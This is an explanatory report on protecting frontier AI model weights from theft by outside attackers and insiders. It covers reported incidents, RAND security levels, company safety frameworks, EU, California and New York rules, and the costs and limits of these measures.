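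Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the companies that collect human feedback for Anthropic used its models without the filters that should have blocked requests related to biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The lapse involved about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

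Those filters don't protect weights, but the controls that do are also software with settings, and the same thing could happen to them. A published list of controls is therefore evidence of what a company intends to run. To know that a control is running, the company has to send it requests it should refuse, such as an attempt to open a checkpoint from an unapproved laptop, and raise an alarm if one succeeds.

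### The recording device at OpenAI

Insider cases test different controls, because the suspect already has a badge and an account. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. The engineer had worked at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days.

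Security footage placed the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the engineer entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found a second, similar recorder with the engineer's wallet and identity card. Prosecutors also say the engineer had used a workplace tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. These are allegations, and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

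OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press report *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). It said this while the FBI was still investigating. Even if the statement turns out to be right, it isn't evidence that the weight controls stopped anyone, since the complaint doesn't accuse the engineer of trying to get weights.

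Most of the controls on weight copies could not have prevented the alleged recording:

- Hardware keys and device checks protect logins, and a recorder doesn't need to log in to anything to pick up a conversation.
- Two-party approval applies to requests for access, and nobody requested any.
- Egress limits on the weight systems don't cover a device that someone can carry out in a pocket.
- Encrypting the weights doesn't protect what executives say about them.

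Compartments for knowledge are more relevant. According to the complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, so OpenAI had a need-to-know rule. If the allegations are true, OpenAI didn't enforce it at the door. Tucker notes that the room also had no camera when the device went in. In zero-trust terms, the company had a policy but no enforcement point. The same applies to the enquiries about rooms and calendars, although the complaint's summary doesn't show how much the tool revealed. A calendar that shows an executive meeting only to invitees would have revealed less.

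DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that some researchers think the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems right for access to buildings and meetings. The case less clearly supports reducing the number of people who can open weights, because the engineer allegedly sought information that was already restricted to a closed group.

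The case is relevant to model weights mainly because overheard meetings could help someone prepare a later theft. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research and the company's technical progress. Someone who overheard enough of them might learn which model is worth stealing, and perhaps which people or suppliers to approach.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

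On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups but not capable states. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has researched how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

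*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can compare a company's published controls with RAND's list but can't count how many people have standing access, look at the exceptions or watch a red team at work. The two parts of RAND's third level that matter most for copies, a ban on reading weights directly and a limit of 20 people who can make copies, are hard to check from outside.

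Despite this objection, the true rating may not be higher, because an assessor without access will miss unpublished strengths and will also fail to notice when controls exist only on paper. Nobody noticed that the test environment was misconfigured or that the filters were missing until somebody looked closely.

Anthropic's own description of its protections fits the reported rating quite well. Its February 2026 report states which attackers the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop, and we can set this beside RAND's definition of SL3:

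| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies | Can likely stop them | In scope |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Can likely stop them | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Can likely stop them | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with resources like a state's | Not designed for them | Out of scope |
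| State programmes that specifically target the company | Not designed for them | Out of scope |

RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with real access. Anthropic excludes them from its published scope, saying that defending against them would need investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". On that scope alone, Anthropic promises somewhat less than RAND's SL3.

In August, Appendix 6.4 of Anthropic's second risk report again put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who can combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the bar for protecting against them, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Its statement about itself deserves some weight because admissions against a company's own interest are usually more credible than boasts. Its view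 of competitors deserves less, because it has no more access to their internal systems than RAND reportedly had to Anthropic's.

Anthropic also gave three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. Providers whose security varies keep bringing new computing capacity online, which gives attackers more places to try. Models improve faster than defences, so attackers become more capable. And as the company makes it harder to imitate a model from its answers or to use it without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. If Anthropic is right, a company would have to improve its security every year to keep the same rating.

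Outsiders have too little information to assess most individual controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* refers to more than 100 security controls, of which the risk reports describe only ten. The company says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards for security audits. Such audits can confirm that a company follows its procedures, such as reviewing access rights every quarter, but they are not designed to test whether a determined attacker could still get the weights.

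The next steps Rosen recommends for the companies resemble zero trust and compartmentalisation. Mehta (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*: the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. Rosen also thinks the companies would benefit from seeing the government's classified threat assessments. These would help fill a basic gap in the evidence, because intelligence agencies may know about attempts to steal weights that the companies never detected.

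### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people who had received copies rather than through a break-in. The 2026 incidents described above include no confirmed theft either. OpenAI has seen no sign that the arrested engineer took weights, and the contractors who used a stray key to reach Anthropic's models did not obtain any weights.

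It would be comforting to conclude that the defences work, but the record would look much the same if some thefts had succeeded, since thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A company that did discover a theft might keep it secret to protect its reputation or an investigation. How much the silence should reassure us depends on the chance that a theft would become public. If *t* is the probability we gave to at least one theft before looking at the record, and *d* is the chance that a theft would be publicly confirmed, the probability after finding no confirmed case is:

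**t × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − t × d)**

| Chance that a theft would become public | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 57% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 4% | 13% |

Someone who thinks that only one theft in ten would come to light should barely change their mind because none has been reported. The starting figures are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A lack of reports is reassuring only if thefts are hard to hide, and thefts of weights are probably easy to hide.

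The record is also short. If five companies had each held valuable weights for three years, fifteen company-years without a theft would still be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 18% for each company, by the formula used for red teams, and a risk that high would be alarming. This calculation generously assumes that any theft would certainly have become public.

The record also doesn't show whether the defences were good or serious attempts were lacking. An attacker who can download a nearly equivalent model, or train an imitation on a better model's answers, has less reason to attempt an expensive break-in. Both alternatives were available for most of the period. They become less useful as the best private models pull ahead of public ones and companies restrict who can query the private models, so a state that had no reason to steal weights in 2024 may have one now.

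## What do company policies and laws require?

No law requires an AI company to reach a particular RAND security level. Companies decide most of the details themselves, in published safety frameworks that describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union (EU) has a code of practice that calls for one. What a regulator can enforce therefore depends heavily on what each company chose to put in its framework.

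### Five frameworks compared

The table compares five companies' frameworks. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 editions, which are among the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some details in those rows may be out of date, because all five companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

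| Company | Segmentation | Devices | Weight copies | Attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Segmented networks | Approved and monitored devices | Restricted storage locations | Criminals, corporate spies, staff without access to weights |
| OpenAI | Segmented networks, isolated workloads | Managed devices that meet a baseline | No limit | "External and internal adversaries" |
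| Google DeepMind | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Through RAND's levels | Depends on the model, from SL2 to SL4 |
| Meta | Not specified | Not specified | Few people have access to the riskiest models | Hackers, not defined further |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A motivated attacker without state backing |

None of the five sets a maximum number of copies. They differ most on which attackers the controls must stop, and this matters more than any single control because it determines how strong all the controls have to be.

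Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. In the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It can change individual controls as long as the protections remain at least as robust overall.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4. For its own models of this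 kind, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which isn't meant to stop the state attackers that SL4 is for.

Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing alone but a weaker one against committing to SL4. A company can often improve the security of its stored weights without stopping work, though stricter security may slow its research.

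The industry recommendations also include compartments strict enough to restrain a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers once models can automate AI research. Anthropic's own non-binding plans from October 2024, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), were more modest. The company intended to divide access by type of asset "to limit blast radius from attacks" and to give researchers tools that don't give direct access to the weights.

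In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic changed a single footnote in its policy to put all sophisticated insiders out of scope. The previous wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explicitly requires zero trust principles, along with segmentation, managed devices and need-to-know access, for models that reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Two-party approval is optional, since the framework states only that access "may require additional approvals". OpenAI also describes the whole appendix containing these requirements as illustrative examples, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it "will require" these practices.

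OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

The level above High is "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's list of security controls covers only High models, and the company expected to update the framework before any model went beyond that level. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it announced extra protection and encryption for the weights. On 18 August, it was still planning to revise the framework. Two weeks later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the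 model had reached Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale of security levels (SLs). The September 2025 edition recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's requirements for each level are public, and SL3, for example, allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. But Google aims only for general alignment with each level, so it hasn't clearly committed to that limit.

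In its February 2025 edition, Meta promised to prevent theft of models in its most dangerous category only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. An auditor has no way to decide whether a missing control was impracticable or just expensive.

### Which promises can anyone check?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by matching the best existing framework on each criterion.

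The scores cover all risk management, and weight security is a small part of that. They measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the ranking is out of date, but the main criticism still applies. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" let a company decide later what it promised. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute likewise judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

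Stelling and colleagues favour pairing measurable conditions, so that if a model reaches a stated level of risk, a control must reach a stated level of effectiveness. For example, a company could write that once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, at most 20 people may copy its weights, and a red team must fail to remove more than 1% of a dummy file in a month. An auditor could test both conditions, but not whether a company has "embraced" zero trust principles, as OpenAI puts it.

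### The EU's code, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

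Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on weights, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

Each signatory to the Code sets a security goal and specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. The Code doesn't specify how much access those insiders have, so it is unclear whether a company could comply while excluding staff who can request the weights, as Anthropic does under ASL-3.

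The Code's general security measures include zero trust, multi-factor login, and limits on sharing devices and accounts. Further rules cover "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public can't download, even if millions of people use the model through a chatbot.

| Subject | What a signatory has to do | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | List every device and location that stores weights | Search for copies that aren't on the list |
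| Unmanaged devices | Prevent unauthorised copying to them and raise an alert if it happens | Try to copy a dummy file to one |
| Encryption | Encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a secure chip | Examine the settings and find the keys |
| Loading | Decrypt weights only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep data without power | Look for unencrypted weights on the drives of serving nodes |
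| Use | Apply confidential computing where appropriate | Hard to check, because the company judges what is appropriate |
| Access | Authorise only the people and software that need it, and review the list at least every six months | Compare the list with current projects |
| Unrestricted access | Limit how many people can reach weights without a hardened interface | Count them, though the Code sets no maximum |

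The register is probably the most demanding item. It covers every location, so a checkpoint that a researcher forgot on an old server is a breach of the rules as well as a risk. A developer may also need information from others to complete it. For instance, Anthropic has no access to the accounts where AWS keeps Claude for Bedrock, so it needs AWS to tell it what is there.

The Code lets a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. A model weaker than one the public can already download is exempt from the security rules, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

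OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to summarise publicly how it follows the Code, and the framework's security headings closely match the Code's. Besides the protections for weights already described, it lists rate limits and regular access reviews, but not a register of copies. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so the company may well keep one. Signatories have to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which can see more than the public does.

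The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate models under Article 92. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties are for breaking the Act. The Code isn't a law, so a signatory without a register wouldn't automatically owe a fine, but it would have to explain how it could protect copies it hadn't recorded.

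### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

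The Act contains no rules on segmentation, devices, encryption or the number of copies. Legislators left them out deliberately. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" and only required developers to explain their own.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule also gives a company a reason to write its framework vaguely. The claim "we encrypt every copy of our weights" would be false if the company forgot a single checkpoint, so it is safer to write "we encrypt weights as appropriate", which is almost impossible to disprove.

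Anthropic supported the Act and argues that it stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments later, which is true of commitments in the document that the Act covers. For Anthropic, that document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which includes weight protection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains a separate, voluntary policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy wouldn't breach the legal framework, although the Act also prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

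The Act gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a company that discovered a stolen copy before anyone had used it to cause harm wouldn't have to report the theft, so the Act does little to make thefts of weights public.

The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the final law. It called for protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which is closer to naming an attacker than anything in California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 with amendments that align it more closely with SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Like SB 53, the Act will require large developers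 to describe how they secure unreleased weights. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

These fines are small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This suggests that a modest federal bill would be more likely to pass than a demanding one.

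### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force's draft is much more specific than any of these laws, but no company has to follow it. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. The catalogue covers every kind of computer system, so it leaves many choices to the organisation that adopts it. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues make those choices for a company that expects attacks from the most capable states.

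Several of the draft's rules on isolation and custodians are stricter or more specific than the catalogue's. For example, the draft requires a custodian's approval, whereas two-person approval is optional in the catalogue. The draft also sets how often staff must be rescreened, which the catalogue leaves to each organisation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite SP 800-53 in their security documents, so they use the same vocabulary as the draft. The citations are weak evidence of how strong their controls are, because two companies can adopt the same control with very different settings.

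The draft's contributors are also considering how people could use a model that has no ordinary network connection. luiscosio describes prototypes that pass questions and answers through very narrow channels, such as a serial cable, light or sound. These prototypes aren't practical for today's models. Another user in the discussion objected that attackers can always learn from a model's answers, however well the company protects its weights. A narrow channel reduces that risk too, because it limits how many answers an attacker can collect.

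### A rule that no system could check

Most of these rules use facts that a company's systems already hold, such as which team someone is on or which laptop they are using. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive based on nationality, which those systems did not already hold. According to RUSI, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security, and it and Anthropic disagreed about a flaw that might let adversaries get round the model's safeguards.

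Anthropic suspended access for all customers. In the notation used earlier for a policy engine, the directive added a seventh term:

**allow = the six existing terms AND not a foreign national**

Because an unknown term counts as false, a system with no reliable record of anyone's nationality has to refuse everyone, including US citizens.

Anthropic couldn't have used location in place of nationality, because blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the US and cut off Americans abroad. Business customers were even harder to check, because one API key may serve a company with staff in a dozen countries, or an app with users Anthropic has no direct contact with. If a million foreign nationals had been using the models, even a check that wrongly cleared only 1% of them would have left 10,000 people with forbidden access.

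The company has personnel files for employees, but a policy engine can't use the information in them until somebody connects the two systems. The legal category can also be complicated, since US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, while the directive referred to any foreign national. Programs raise another problem, because a job has a workload identity but no nationality. The company would have to trace each job to the person who started it and decide what to do about jobs that several people maintain.

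Tensions had eased somewhat by the G7 summit later that month. President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the White House began working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is.

A company can prepare for such an order more easily with its weights than with its chatbot. If only 20 people can copy the weights, the company can verify their nationalities by hand in an afternoon and record the results before an order arrives. It would need legal advice first, because US employment law restricts treating staff differently by citizenship unless a law or government order requires it.

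## What do the measures cost, and are they worth it?

Companies publish very little about what they spend on protecting weights. Much of the burden is slower work, which doesn't appear in any budget. The clearest public figure is for staffing. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just inside the 5–10% that the company had expected its ASL-3 standard to require. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8%, so its security staff had apparently grown more slowly than the rest of the company. These employees also protect customer data and other secrets, so only part of their work goes to protecting weights.

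### Lost time and idle hardware

Two-party approval takes time from both people. In the earlier example, 200 people each request access to weights twice a week. If the requester waits 30 minutes and the approver spends five minutes reading each request, the 400 requests take about 233 hours a week. That is about 3% of the group's working time, or nearly six full-time jobs. With only ten people on the access list, the total falls to about 12 hours. A short list saves time as well as reducing risk, provided that the other 190 people can do their work without opening the weights.

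Separate clusters leave some machines idle. Suppose two teams each need up to 600 serving nodes, but rarely at the same time. If 1,000 shared nodes would be enough for both, giving each team its own cluster means buying 1,200, or 20% more.

Some controls don't noticeably slow people down. Anthropic wrote that its stricter code reviews had improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", but it was judging its own work and published no measurements.

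### The price of stopping a state

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's scale to the protection of research methods and found that the first two levels impose little burden, the third imposes noticeable constraints, and the fourth and fifth would probably reshape how a company operates. At the fourth level, employees would work remotely only from approved places, report certain relationships and be screened when they leave secure workspaces. The fifth could include living quarters on site. Protecting weights should be less disruptive than protecting methods, because a company can keep weights on a few servers.

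Estimates of how long SL5 would take range from one year to five:

- Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, expected about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, assuming a top-priority government effort and AI systems with superhuman cybersecurity skills.
- Nevo's essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years.
- Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to.
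- *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, suggests that the research and development could take five years.

They differ partly because Dean assumes far more help from governments and AI than a company can count on. Some of the work is also hard to speed up. Chip makers need years to add security features, and moving supply chains to the United States would take years too, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

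Nevo's essay puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions", presumably of dollars. That figure seems to cover building whole facilities, so the extra cost of securing them should be lower. Much less information is available on the cost of SL4, but installing SL4's specialised hardware would also take a company more than a few weeks.

### Falling behind less careful rivals

A company that adopts strict compartments may fall behind one that doesn't. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force and wants much stronger security, warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Government clearances are also too slow for the industry, which employs many foreign engineers whom it can't easily replace with US citizens.

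RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefit of strict measures was worth the expense for a particular company. Most experts on both sides accepted that the measures would be expensive and that they were needed to stop strong attackers.

A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have been seven months behind the US frontier on average since 2023. Suppose a company has a seven-month lead over a foreign rival, and security slows its research by 10%. Over a year, it loses 1.2 months of the lead. If a theft would cost it all seven months, security pays for itself when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by at least:

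**1.2 ÷ 7 ≈ 17 percentage points**

If security slows research by only 1%, a reduction of 1.7 points is enough to make it worthwhile. This calculation overstates what the company loses, because a thief gets its current model but not the ability to build the next one. It also leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, which could matter far more than the lead.

The case for security looks weaker when the rival is another American company, because that rival gains from the first company's delays whether or not anyone steals anything. Nevo accepts that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, and adds that it would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Both points favour a rule that applies to every developer. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more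 and should be required to. A US rule would solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't bind foreign developers.

A company can also avoid much of the burden by compartmentalising its weights rather than everything its researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its research methods. Its researchers could then discuss each other's experiments freely, even though few of them could copy a checkpoint. The limits on access to the weights would still hinder interpretability researchers.

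### Hiding problems from the people who should see them

Secrecy can also make a company less safe. A safety researcher outside a project may not hear about a dangerous test result, an outside evaluator may get access too late, and an employee who wants to report wrongdoing may not have the evidence.

Outside evaluators are already short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model before release instead of weeks. Axios links this to the race to release models, so it isn't evidence that security rules are to blame. But slow security procedures do more damage when the testing period is short. An evaluator that spends two of its five days waiting for an account loses 40% of its time. Developers can avoid this by vetting evaluators and setting up their accounts before the model is ready.

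Each compartment could include a safety reviewer allowed to read its test results and incident logs. But a reviewer who covers every compartment becomes a valuable target for an attacker. Giving reviewers the results but not the weights limits that risk, and most safety decisions don't require a copy of the model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among the measures for their second level, so they see it as part of good security. Their fourth level is harder to reconcile with whistleblowing because it includes surveillance of staff for signs of insider risk and company review of what employees publish. A manager could use the same tools to find a spy or an employee who had complained to a regulator. A reporting channel outside the company's monitoring would help, as would a rule that security staff can't use their logs to identify people who use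 the channel.

The secrecy objection is therefore weak against limits on weight copies, since a whistleblower needs documents, not a 2 TB file. It is much stronger against compartmentalising knowledge, because people can't report a problem they aren't allowed to learn about, whatever reporting channels they have.

### Other ways to get the capabilities

Protecting weights might also achieve little if a rival can get similar capabilities another way, such as distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers.

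On 8 September 2026, three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies were doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The targeted models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

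Controls on weight copies can't stop distillation campaigns, and egress limits help little because five billion tokens, at about four characters each, come to roughly 20 GB of text, or 1% of the size of the 2 TB model. A developer has to look for suspicious accounts instead, which is difficult because the campaigns spread their requests over many accounts and platforms, as CyberScoop reports. A blanket ban on distillation would also hurt honest users. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that academics use the technique in their research.

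An attacker could also steal research methods, which take up very little data. Dean assumes that a thief could get useful secrets by taking 1 KB of notes a month. A 2 TB model is two billion times larger, although Dean puts the difference at about a million. Even if output were limited to an average of 25 kilobits per second, as in RAND's SL4, 1 KB would get out in a third of a second.

Employees may be able to leak the notes from memory, without copying them off a computer. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at a leading company have broad access to its methods and that 0.5% of them are passing secrets to a foreign power. At that rate, at least one person is almost certainly doing so. If only 100 people had access, the chance would still be 39%.

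Methods can be more valuable than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. After two years at that pace, a developer needs only an eighth as much. Someone who steals a new method can use it in several generations of models, but they need computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from it.

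A fourth route is to download an open-weight model, which is legal and free.

| Route | What the attacker gets | What else they need | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The whole model at once, possibly before release | Hardware to run it | Access checks, compartments, egress limits |
| Distillation | An imitation of what the model shows its users | A model to train, computing power, many accounts | Account checks, usage limits, withholding the model |
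| Stealing research methods | Help with building several generations of models | Computing power, data, skilled engineers | Compartments for knowledge, vetting of staff |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete model, usually some months behind | Hardware to run it | Very little once the weights are public |

The other routes do reduce the value of protecting weights. If an equivalent open model appears seven months later on average, a perfectly protected model stays exclusive for about seven months. In *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. This was less than six months after Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, so for this capability,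 protecting the weights gave defenders only a few months to repair vulnerable software.

A few months can still be worth having, particularly if defenders use them. Distillation also gives an attacker less than stolen weights do, because a distiller learns only from the model's answers. If the model refuses to help with biological weapons, its answers reveal much less about them than its weights contain. Outsiders can't query a model that a company uses only internally, and such a model may be well ahead of anything public. The objection is therefore convincing for an ordinary commercial model but much less so for an unreleased one with dangerous capabilities.

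The routes also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that companies must secure the weights adequately before they can protect their research methods, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### If a determined state will get in anyway

Some security specialists think no company can protect a file in daily use against a top-priority operation by a major state. They also doubt that any company would accept the necessary isolation, and expect companies to adopt a weaker version and treat it as equivalent. On this view, companies should spend the money on preparing for a theft.

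RAND's judgement that SL5 isn't yet achievable gives the argument some support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 policy, cites RAND's view as a reason the company may be unable to meet its higher security standards without help from the national security community.

An imperfect defence can still be useful. Suppose a state makes one serious attempt a year to steal a model's weights, and better security cuts its chance of success from 50% to 25%. Over three years, the chance of at least one theft falls from 88% to 58%. A theft is still more likely than not, but the average wait for the first one doubles from two years to four, and a model stolen two years later is worth far less to the thief.

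States also have limited resources and can give only a handful of operations the highest priority. A company that can stop ordinary operations forces a state to use one of its few best teams or give up. Thiergart similarly argues that companies can make attacks much more expensive even if they can't rule them out. She adds that security would still matter if China caught up, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other's models.

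Preparing for a theft is worthwhile too, and much of it is cheap. A company can watermark its copies and agree in advance whom to warn if one leaks. It can also give software makers early access to a model that is good at hacking, so they can fix flaws before a thief uses the model to find them. These steps don't get the stolen copy back, and if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, they may not make up for losing it. Prevention therefore deserves more of the budget for such a model than for one whose main danger is hacking.

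### Which measures are worth it at any threat level?

Some measures pay for themselves by protecting against ordinary criminals and careless mistakes, so a company can start on them before settling the argument about state attackers. Deleting old copies can also save money. At an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 50 unneeded checkpoints of 14 TB each costs $14,000 a month.

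| Measure | Main cost | When it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies, expiry dates and deletion | Setting up the software | At any threat level |
| Hardware keys, approved devices, short-lived credentials | Some inconvenience for staff | At any threat level |
| Narrow rights for programs and AI agents | Engineering time | At any threat level |
| Two-party approval and separate network zones | Waiting, some idle hardware | When the model is better than anything free to download |
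| No direct reading of weights, few people who can copy them | Some research tools stop working | When insiders or organised criminals are a serious threat |
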